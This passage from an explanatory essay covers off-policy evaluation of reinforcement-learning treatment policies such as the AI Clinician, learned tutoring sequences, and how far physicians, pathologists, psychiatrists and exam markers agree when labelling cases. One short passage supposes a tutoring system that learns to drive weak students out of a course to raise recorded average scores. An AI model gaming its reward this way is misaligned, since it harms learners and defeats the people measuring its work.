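Records also leave people out, rarely at random. In the AI Clinician's data, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor prescribed antibiotics and took a sample to test for microbes. In the larger database, about 900,000 patients lacked one or the other, and Komorowski and colleagues treat all of them as free of sepsis. Most surely were, but if a doctor overlooked an infection, the data would omit both the patient and the result of the mistake.

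The outcome can also be missing from the records. The larger database did not record 90-day survival, so the researchers used survival until discharge from hospital. At the Boston hospital, 11.3% of patients died before discharge and 18.9% within 90 days, which suggests about two in five of the deaths within 90 days happened after discharge. A reward based on survival until discharge would count these patients as successes.

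Even for patients in the data, many measurements are missing, because staff measure some things only when they see a reason to. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, had to fill in missing values for two thirds of the patients in their larger database. For half of those patients, at least 87% of the data was filled in. The researchers used the previous measurement or, where there was none, the next one, which gave the system a test result before anyone had done the test.

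In education, students who leave a course have no final result. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a completion rate of 3.13% for large open online courses in 2017–18. Suppose a course has fifty strong students who would score 80 on the final test and fifty weak ones who would score 50. If everyone stays, the average is 65. If the lessons become so discouraging that all the weak students quit, the average recorded score rises to 80, although nobody has learned more. A system rewarded according to that average would learn to drive weak students away.

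### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

The figures of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for doctors come from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would have done from records of decisions made under another. The usual method, importance weighting, looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and counts them more heavily to make up for those whose doctors did something else. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, set out the mathematics. Each patient's history gets a weight

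w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_doc(a₁|s₁) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_doc(a_T|s_T)

where π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, π_doc(a|s) is the probability that doctors take it, and T is the number of steps. The estimate is the sum of w × R over all histories, where R is the reward, divided by the number of histories.

The method works well on the drug in the table if the record shows which cases were severe. To evaluate a policy of never giving the drug, it gives treated patients weight 0, because the policy would not have treated them. Doctors left 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases untreated, so each untreated mild case counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each untreated severe case counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. With 360 mild and 40 severe survivors among the untreated, the estimated survival rate is (360 × 1.25 + 40 × 5)/1,000 = 65%, which is correct. If the record doesn't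 show severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight and the estimate is 80%. That is higher than the 73.5% the hospital achieved, so withholding a useful drug would look like an improvement.

Longer treatments create a second problem, even when the record is complete, because fewer histories match the new policy at every step. If doctors take the recommended action half the time, only about one history in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) will match over ten steps, and each match gets a weight of 1,024. Among 10,000 patients, about ten will match. If twelve match by chance and all survive, the estimated survival rate is 12 × 1,024/10,000, or about 123%.

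Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients keeps the estimate below 100%. Komorowski and colleagues used this version, called weighted importance sampling. It introduces some bias, which shrinks as the data grow, and the estimate still rests on twelve people. Researchers can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry about as much information. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2019), which members of the AI Clinician team helped to write, recommends checking the effective sample size, whether the system had access to the information that doctors used, and whether its recommendations make clinical sense.

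For the AI Clinician, matches were probably rare. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the system's. To avoid weights of exactly zero, the researchers gave the recommended action a probability of 99% and spread the remaining 1% over the other actions. A mismatch still shrinks the weight sharply. If doctors chose a particular non-recommended action in 20% of cases, one step with that action multiplies the weight by about 0.002.

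The claimed value of 84.5 is suspiciously high. A survivor with eighteen steps of records has a discounted reward of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. Survivors with shorter records have higher discounted rewards, but an average of 84.5 is still possible only if very few patients die, and 16.4% of this population died in hospital. Either the policy would save nearly everyone, or a small number of survivors dominate the estimate. The second explanation is much more likely, because attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for more than a decade.

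Researchers have looked for steadier estimators. Yu and Huang describe the *doubly robust* method, which starts from a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision it is

V̂(s) + w · (r − R̂(s,a))

where V̂(s) is the predicted value of the new policy, r the reward that followed and R̂(s,a) the reward the model predicted. If the prediction is good, the term in brackets is small and an extreme weight does less damage. But a doctor's unrecorded reason for giving a drug distorts the prediction and the weights together, so the method offers no protection against it.

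### Why giving no drugs scored well

Komorowski and colleagues had also scored two artificial policies for comparison, one that chose treatments at random and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that the no-drug policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs, a result they said "does not pass the smell test".

The drug in the table shows how this can happen. Suppose doctors face the decision ten times for each patient, and each time leave 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones untreated. About 11% of mild patients (0.8¹⁰) will then go through all ten steps without the drug, but only about one in ten million severe patients (0.2¹⁰) will. Such a severe patient would get an enormous weight, which would correct the estimate, but the hospital's records contain none. Every history that matches the no-drug policy belongs to a mild case, so the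 estimated survival is about 90% when the true figure is 65%.

Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-drug policy, saying that its estimate considers only the healthiest patients. They deny that the explanation applies to the AI Clinician, which recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They argue that if the system had benefited from the same bias, it would mostly have recommended giving nothing. This shows that the system didn't score well simply by withholding drugs, but it doesn't establish that the score is sound, because the method scores every policy using the patients whose doctors happened to follow it, and those patients may differ from the rest in other ways.

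Jeter and colleagues make the same point about difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. If the AI Clinician would have acted differently, the patient's history gets almost no weight, so the death hardly affects the system's score. Komorowski and colleagues reply that little can be inferred from cases where the doctors and the system disagree, whichever was right. This seems correct, and it is a serious limitation, because those are the cases in which the system would have to show that it improves on the doctors' decisions.

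Another criticism, from Jeter and colleagues, is weaker. They trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and described one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one case is little evidence, especially since the patient's doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours. The example shows that the general method can produce alarming advice, but not that the AI Clinician did. Both groups agreed that the system was not ready to treat anyone.

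### Later studies in intensive care

One response to these problems is to keep the new policy close to what doctors do. Liu and colleagues' ventilator system, EZ-Vent, first learns to predict which settings doctors would choose, and then picks only among the likely ones. More patients' histories match such a policy, so the estimates rest on more patients. The researchers estimated that EZ-Vent would lower hospital mortality. However, a policy that stays close to ordinary practice can't improve on it much.

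Another response is to ask a narrower question. The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, applied reinforcement learning to one decision in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second one, vasopressin. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors had waited until 0.37. Doctors vary widely in when they add vasopressin, so the records contain many early and late starts to compare.

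OVISS also estimated that the earlier start would save lives. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting such studies, considers the benefit larger than expected and advises caution. In randomised trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with no effect. However, those trials mostly tested whether to use the drug, while OVISS examined when to start it. In one of them, VASST, vasopressin appeared to help patients on lower doses of norepinephrine, which fits the learned policy. OVISS's estimate could still be confounded, since patients who get vasopressin early may differ from those who get it late. A randomised trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* is now comparing early and late starts in 13 hospitals.

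Some recent research combines recorded outcomes with expert opinion. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how critical care physicians respond to AI advice on sepsis cases. The researchers used past records to estimate how much better the recommended treatments were than the ones doctors had originally prescribed, but relied on experts' ratings to decide which combination of doses was optimal in a given case.

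### Learned teaching sequences

Choosing a student's next exercise is a similar task for a tutoring program. The state is what the student knows, the action is the exercise, and the reward is a later test result. Singla, Rafferty and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Education*, point out that the program has to infer what the student knows from their answers, and that test results are late and noisy. Confounding occurs here too. If teachers give extra practice to struggling students, the records will associate extra practice with low marks.

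Developers can experiment in education more easily than in intensive care, because an unhelpful exercise wastes only a few minutes. A program can assign exercises partly at random, so that the teacher's judgement no longer affects which students get which exercises. Singla and colleagues describe platforms that do this with *multi-armed bandits*, methods that try several versions of a lesson and give later students the more successful ones more often. This works best when results come quickly. If the result that matters is an exam next summer, a whole year of students will have used the program before it can learn anything from their exam results.

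Researchers have tested many times whether students learn more from these sequences. *Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviews the experiments that compared learned sequences with simpler ways of ordering material. In more than half of them, students did significantly better with the learned sequence. Learned sequences succeeded most often when ideas from psychology and the learning sciences constrained the system. That makes sense because schools can supply little data, and a theory that students forget, or that some topics depend on others, rules out many bad sequences before training begins. The results also depend on the comparison, since a random order is easier to beat than a sequence designed by a good teacher.

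### Simulated students

A program can play a game millions of times to learn it, but no school has millions of students on whom to train a teaching policy. Developers can instead build a model of a student and train the policy on that before trying it on people. Singla and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no realistic simulators of this kind existed.

A teaching policy trained on an unrealistic simulated student can work badly for real ones. Suppose the simulated student has a 50% chance of learning a word each time it appears and never forgets one. The best policy is then to drop each word as soon as the student has learned it, since any review wastes time. But if real students forget 30% of their words every week, after four weeks without review they will remember only about 24% of them (0.7⁴), while the simulated student still remembers them all. More training on the same simulation doesn't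 help, because the simulated student never needs review.

Zhai and colleagues try to avoid two errors of this sort in AI-Tutor, a system for learning languages online. Its reward covers remembering old material as well as learning new material, so reviews can also raise the reward. The system also estimates the chance that a learner will give up, and reduces the value of later rewards accordingly. In an evaluation on 23 million records from 33,700 learners, AI-Tutor did better than rival methods on course completion, final test scores and amount of material covered. These records show how learners responded to the words they were given, so any estimate for a different sequence depends on how well a model predicts what they would remember and when they would give up.

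Testing the policy on people removes that dependence. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) trained a system to decide when students working on a text could use a generative AI tool. They used a model of students and a reward based on theories of learning, including the idea that struggling with a problem before seeing a solution helps. They then compared the system with unlimited access and with no access in an experiment with 105 students. Students whose access the system controlled did better on the final test than those with unlimited access, and judged their own performance more accurately. Compared with students who had no access, they showed only tentative signs of making fewer errors and spending less time on the task. The result supports delaying access to the tool, but doesn't establish how much better a learned schedule is than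 withholding the tool entirely.

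## How much experts agree with one another

Where recorded outcomes are missing or misleading, developers can ask experts to judge a system's answers or decisions. An *expert label* is a qualified person's recorded judgement of a case, action or answer, used as data. If one doctor would pass an answer and another would fail it, the reward depends on which of them reads it. Developers therefore need to know the labels' *reliability*, which is how far repeated judgements of the same case agree. When reliability is low, a single label is a poor guide even to what other experts think. Highly reliable labels can still be wrong, because experts can share a mistake.

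### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two people label the same way. It can be high by chance alone. If two doctors each pass a random 95% of answers, they will agree on about 90% of all the answers.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two people labelled cases independently, each using each label at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

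Suppose two physicians each pass 77% of answers and disagree on 22.5%, so they agree on 77.5%. By chance, they would both pass 59.3% of answers (0.77²) and both fail 5.3% (0.23²), so they would agree on 64.6%. Kappa is then (0.775 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If these physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of answers but each passed half of all answers, kappa would be 0.55. If each passed 87%, it would be close to zero. A difference in kappa between two studies may therefore come from the cases rather than the experts.

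Researchers often measure agreement between marks on a scale with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in marks (a measure of how spread out they are) that comes from differences between the things being marked. Suppose essay marks have a variance of 16, of which 9 comes from differences between the essays, 1 from some markers being more generous than others, and 6 from everything else. The intraclass correlation is then 9/16, or 0.56. This is also the correlation to expect between the marks of two randomly chosen markers.

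### HealthBench

The figures of 77% and 22.5% come from HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. A language model generated most of the conversations from material the physicians had listed. Physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation that passed a filter for relevance, realism and consistency.

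Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to assess Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per question. About 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid.

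OpenAI measured agreement using 34 criteria that several physicians had validated and that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer recognises an emergency. It reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. This seems to conflict with physicians splitting on 22.5% of answers, which would mean they agreed on 77.5%. The range is probably *macro-F1*, which gives passes and fails equal weight even though passes are much more common.

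The F1 for a label is twice the number of answers to which both physicians gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two physicians used it. For the two physicians above, F1 is 0.85 for passes and 0.51 for fails, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.68. *Does the Citation Matter?* found almost the same value, 0.681, for physicians in a sample of 3,000 HealthBench examples.

The same two physicians therefore agree 77.5% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.68 and a kappa of 0.36. When one of them fails an answer, the other also fails it only about half the time, which is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to catch bad advice.

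In the same sample, the language model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.707. Such comparisons depend on which physicians the researchers choose. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared an automated judge with two groups of physicians. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.779 with a group of mostly residents, who are still in training, and 0.738 with a more senior group.

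### Why two graders differ

Markers can disagree for different reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy. Suppose a panel gives each of two essays an average of 12 marks out of 20, and three other markers then grade both.

| | Panel average | Lenient marker | Marker who values style | Changeable marker, Monday | Changeable marker, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well argued, clumsily written | 12 | 15 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
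| Weakly argued, well written | 12 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13 |

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) calls differences in overall leniency *level noise*. An exam board can correct the lenient marker by subtracting three from every mark that person gives. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as with the marker who values style. This person's marks average 12, so subtracting a fixed number won't help. The board would have to decide how much style should count, and tell the markers. *Occasion noise* is a change in the same person's judgement from one day to another.

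From Monday's marks alone, the changeable marker seems to value argument over style. Only the second marking shows that the preference wasn't stable. In *Marking consistencies*, a study from England's exam regulator Ofqual, markers each graded the same 100 exam scripts once. Researchers calculated each marker's average difference from the principal examiner and the spread of those differences. The average measures leniency, but the spread combines pattern and occasion noise, which can't be separated without a second marking.

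### Where HealthBench's disagreement comes from

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to separate the causes of physicians' disagreement. They used 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, each on whether one answer met one of the 34 criteria. Their statistical model treats a judgement as the sum of an overall average, effects of the physician and the criterion, and a remainder. It divides the variance as follows.

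| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is small, so they were about equally strict. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's share mostly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet, which isn't disagreement. The criterion being applied explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

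Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise. That overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the answer itself. If every physician agrees that one answer is good and another is bad, that difference is still included in the 81.8%.

For yes-or-no labels like these, the kappa of 0.36 is approximately the share of variance that two physicians have in common when they grade the same answer on the same criterion. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 percentage points, so about 20 points must come from differences between answers that both physicians noticed. This leaves roughly 60% of the variance, rather than 82%, for disagreement about particular answers, which is still by far the largest part.

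Other research has found a similar level of agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas report that clinicians in MedHELM, another set of medical tests for language models, had an intraclass correlation of 0.43 when they rated answers on a scale. They contrast this with their own figure of 2.4%, but 0.43 is the share of the variance that clinicians had in common, while 2.4% is the share due to which physician did the grading. It is better to compare 0.43 with 0.36.

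### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain. They used labels that physicians had assigned to some of the conversations in a separate group process. The labels marked some conversations as ambiguously worded or missing information that someone could have supplied, and others as having all the available information but raising a question that medical knowledge doesn't settle.

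| Type of conversation | Judgements on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares each type of uncertainty with the conversations that had none. For missing information, the odds of a split are 0.39 (28.0 to 72.0), which is 2.55 times the odds of 0.15 (13.2 to 86.8) for conversations with no uncertainty. For medical uncertainty, the ratio is almost exactly 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25.

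Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician may accept an answer that gives the usual range with a warning, while another may fail it for not asking about the weight. If the question is instead whether a treatment with conflicting trial results works, both physicians may know that the evidence is mixed and expect the answer to reflect that. This would explain why medical uncertainty made no difference here, and physicians did disagree least on the group of criteria about hedging. But they were grading answers, and they might have disagreed much more if they had chosen the treatment themselves.

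Developers can act on this finding by adding the missing details to their test cases. But this won't remove most of the disagreement, because the type of conversation explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences between medical specialties were small, and a model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement only slightly better than guessing.

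### What two graders cannot show

About 94% of the cases in HealthBench's agreement data had exactly two graders. When the two disagree, there is no majority, so nobody can tell which of them has the unusual opinion.

The overall rate of disagreement doesn't settle this either. Imagine the profession is evenly divided on 45% of answers and unanimous on the rest. Two randomly chosen physicians will disagree on half of the contested answers, or 22.5% of the total. Now imagine that on every answer 87% of physicians agree and 13% dissent, perhaps through carelessness. Two physicians will disagree 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 of the time, or about 22.6%. The profession holds two opinions on many questions in the first case but on none in the second, where most of the disagreement would disappear with more graders.

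No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend having physicians grade the same cases again as the next step, because no description of a case will predict disagreement that arises when a physician's judgement changes from one occasion to the next.

### Breast biopsies

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) measured how often pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, agreed with a panel of three internationally recognised specialists. The panel members read all the biopsies independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed about. Afterwards, 115 American pathologists read 60 biopsies each. They agreed with the panel's final diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, but the rate varied greatly with the diagnosis.

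| Panel's diagnosis | Agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tissue | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The 75.3% agreement rate is probably lower than the rate in ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases and allowed only one slide per biopsy and no second opinions. The difference in agreement between invasive cancer and atypia is more informative than the average, which hides it. Even the panel's members were initially unanimous on only 75% of the biopsies.

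Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed about six months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia, barely above the 48% agreement with the panel. The last two percentages come from different comparisons, but they suggest that much of the disagreement about atypia is occasion noise. If most of it came from pathologists with consistent but different standards, they should agree with themselves much more often than with others.

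Disagreements between pathologists matter more when they would change the treatment, but doctors don't always agree about when that is. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, cancer specialists rated how much discrepancies between pathology reports would affect a patient's care. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.36 between two medical oncologists and 0.20 between two radiation oncologists.

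### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists rely on interviews, and a patient may describe their symptoms differently on another day. When American psychiatrists revised their diagnostic manual, they tested whether two clinicians who interviewed the same patient on separate occasions would reach the same diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports results for 23 diagnoses at eleven academic centres. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder in adults, but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses. It was about zero in adults for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression.

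Some of this disagreement may concern how to classify patients rather than what is wrong with them. Many patients had several conditions at once. The researchers describe a case in which one clinician diagnoses post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem, while another diagnoses only post-traumatic stress because they think it covers all the symptoms. The two would disagree on the other three diagnoses even if they had noticed the same things. Agreement also varied between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at one centre and 0.27 at another, so a single national figure would not describe either centre well.

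In the trials, a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 counted as "good", but roughly the same range is "moderate" on the scale in the breast cancer study above. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to a journal that predates the results, objected to lowering the standard and noted that a study of children's skin lesions had described values of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". Such labels are conventions, and whether a kappa of 0.45 is adequate depends on how the diagnosis will be used. It may be enough for deciding who should have a second interview but not who should start a drug with serious side effects.

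### Exam marking

Exam boards routinely check their markers, which has produced a large body of evidence on agreement in education. In England, senior examiners choose some pupils' answers in advance and give each a "definitive" mark. The boards then mix these answers into the markers' ordinary work, where they typically make up about one in twenty, and the markers don't know which they are. The Ofqual report *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) analysed 16.4 million such checks and similar double markings from 2017.

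The estimated probability that a candidate receives the grade that the definitive marks would give ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of being within one grade was above 0.95. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports from an earlier Ofqual study that markers matched the definitive mark on single questions 95% of the time in physics and 50% in English.

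Agreement on grades also depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose markers' errors on a script's total are normally distributed around the definitive mark, with a standard deviation of two marks. A script one mark above a boundary will then drop a grade about 31% of the time, while a script six marks above it hardly ever will. Wider grades make results more consistent even if marking doesn't improve. Combining papers also makes results more consistent, because a generous mark on one can cancel a harsh mark on another. Rhead and colleagues found that whole qualifications were more consistent than their separate papers.

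In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, the English higher education think tank HEPI uses the report to estimate that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published the figures for 14 subjects only once. Ofqual maintains that marking is generally good and comparable with that in other countries. Rhead and colleagues point out that their method counts every mark but one as a departure, because exam boards record only one mark for each essay even when others would be legitimate.

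Rhead and colleagues are right that a grade can differ from the senior examiner's without being wrong. But a pupil who misses a university place because one marker graded their exam rather than another has still lost it through luck, even if both markers were reasonable.

### Observing lessons

Grading teachers by observation is also difficult because the same teacher's lessons vary. Suppose the scores for single lessons have a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from lasting differences between teachers, 3 from differences between one teacher's lessons, and 3 from the observers. If two observers watch the same lesson, their scores will have an intraclass correlation of (4 + 3)/10, or 0.7. If they watch different lessons by the same teacher, the correlation falls to 4/10, or 0.4.

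The higher figure shows whether observers see the same things in a lesson. The lower one is more relevant to a decision about the teacher's job, and training the observers can't raise it much. Even if they agreed perfectly, it would reach only 4/7, or 0.57, unless they watched more lessons. Developers who use observers' scores to reward a tutoring system must also choose between the two figures, since a system may explain fractions well to one pupil and badly to the next.

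### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Many statistical methods treat disagreement as error and average several judgements to reduce it. This makes sense for occasion noise, where the same expert judges the same case differently at different times. When a pathologist gives two diagnoses for the same slide, the tissue has not changed, and recording both diagnoses does not help the patient. Combining judgements also gives a single answer, which a hospital needs to choose a treatment and a training procedure needs to set a reward.

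Other researchers argue that disagreement is often informative. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Aroyo and Welty, who trace disagreement between labellers to ambiguous material and vague instructions as well as to differences between people. If half of the physicians fail the answer about the child's painkiller because it doesn't include a request for the child's weight, the developer can learn from their objection that the question left out the weight. Averaging the physicians' judgements would give the answer a mediocre score and hide the reason.

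Averaging can also hide a real difference in aims. In the earlier choice between living five years with side effects and four without, the five-year option was better only if w, the value of a year with the side effects, was above 0.8. If half of the doctors set w at 0.9 and half at 0.6, the average is 0.75, and a system trained on it would recommend the four-year option even to patients who would gladly accept the side effects to live longer.

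Discarding disagreement also makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose two panels of physicians each pass or fail the same 100 answers and agree on 70 of them. An automated grader that matches the first panel on 70 answers could match the second on as few as 40 or as many as 100, depending on where the disagreements fall. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Chen and colleagues that gives the same range. If the researchers kept only the first panel's labels, they could not tell whether the grader's 30 mismatches were mistakes or judgements that the second panel shared.

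However, keeping every label can give careless work the same weight as a considered minority opinion. Whether to keep the labels or average them depends on why the experts disagree. To find out, developers can ask some experts to grade the same cases again and ask those who disagree to explain why. If experts contradict their earlier grades without new information, developers should average the labels. If they hold to their judgements and can name the fact or aim that divides them, developers should add the fact to the case or let the answer depend on the patient's aim.

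The hardest cases are those where experts persistently disagree but training requires a single number. If ten physicians each score an answer 5 out of 10, its average is 5. Another answer gets the same average if five physicians score it 10 and five score it 0 because they think it is dangerous. A system trained on the average receives the same reward for both answers, though most hospitals would want to investigate the second before showing it to a patient.

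## Whether experts who agree are right

If ten physicians all give an answer full marks, they may be right, or they may all have learned the same mistake. The *validity* of a judgement is how far it matches what it is supposed to measure. A diagnosis is valid if the patient has the disease, and lesson scores are a valid measure of learning if pupils learn more in higher-scoring lessons.

### What agreement shows

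When experts make their mistakes independently, their agreement is good evidence that they are right. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases (0.8²) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2²), so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. But if both learned the subject from the same outdated textbook and always give the same answer, they agree more often but are right only 80% of the time when they do.

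Adding more experts doesn't correct an error they all share. The earlier essay marks had a variance of 16, of which 9 came from differences between the essays and 7 from the markers. Suppose that 4 of those 9 come from the quality of the argument and 5 from neat handwriting, which is unrelated to it. The intraclass correlation is still 9/16, or 0.56, but the correlation between one marker's score and the quality of the argument is √(4/16), or 0.5. Averaging the scores of a hundred markers removes nearly all the markers' variance and raises the correlation to about √(4/9), or 0.67. More markers can't raise it above that, because they all reward neat handwriting.

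### Experience and reputation

The usual argument for expert labels is that experts have seen many cases, have learned from the results, and report what they learned when they label a new case. If all of that is true, their labels should be accurate, but any of the three claims can be false on its own.

An expert's experience alone is a weak guide to quality. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and only two found a steady improvement with experience on any measure. However, many of these evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current recommendations. Such tests favour recent graduates and are a weaker measure of how well a doctor copes with an unusual patient.

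Reputation isn't a much better guide to accuracy. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts ranked one another consistently, but the rankings poorly predicted how well each person did. A developer who recruits the most respected specialists may therefore not get the best labels.

### When experts can learn from experience

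Daniel Kahneman documented errors in professional judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert can observe predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

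Chess meets both conditions. Poker does too, because good bets win more over time, even though a good player often loses a hand. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also be quick and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted, which seemed to confirm his skill.

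Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different fields. Those who studied decisions looked mainly at people such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking looked at people such as physicists. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of professions:

| Evidence of expertise | Evidence of poor performance | Both, depending on the task |
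|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Kahneman and Klein think the mixed result in the last column is typical, and that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Knowing someone's profession is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust their labels.

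### Four tasks in medicine and teaching

An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug may see the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes. Because the body responds in fairly regular ways and the monitor shows the result for every patient, an anaesthetist's judgement of a dose deserves considerable trust. The same anaesthetist may have no special skill at predicting a patient's memory problems six months later, because someone else will usually see the patient then.

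Radiologists get good feedback on some of their decisions. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, ten of which show a cancer, and sends 40 patients for a biopsy, a test of a tissue sample. The biopsies find eight cancers. Within weeks the radiologist can learn about those eight and about the 32 false alarms. Doctors, perhaps at another hospital, may find the two missed cancers only after the patients develop symptoms. The radiologist is therefore more likely to learn that a "suspicious" label was wrong than that a "clear" label was wrong, so a developer should be more cautious about the "clear" labels.

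Long-term psychiatric prognosis meets neither condition well. Whether a patient with depression will be working in five years depends partly on events that no interview could reveal, such as a divorce or a factory closing. By then the patient may have a different psychiatrist. A gloomy prediction can also lead to more intensive treatment, which may prevent the predicted outcome. But a psychiatrist can often see within days or weeks whether a new drug is making someone drowsy, and can learn from that.

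An observer in a classroom can see at once whether pupils are paying attention, but rarely finds out what they remember a month later. Most feedback on observers' scores comes from other observers, for example when trainees compare their scores with a trainer's. This teaches observers to agree with each other, whether or not their scores are closely related to how much pupils learn.

### Medical practices that failed in trials

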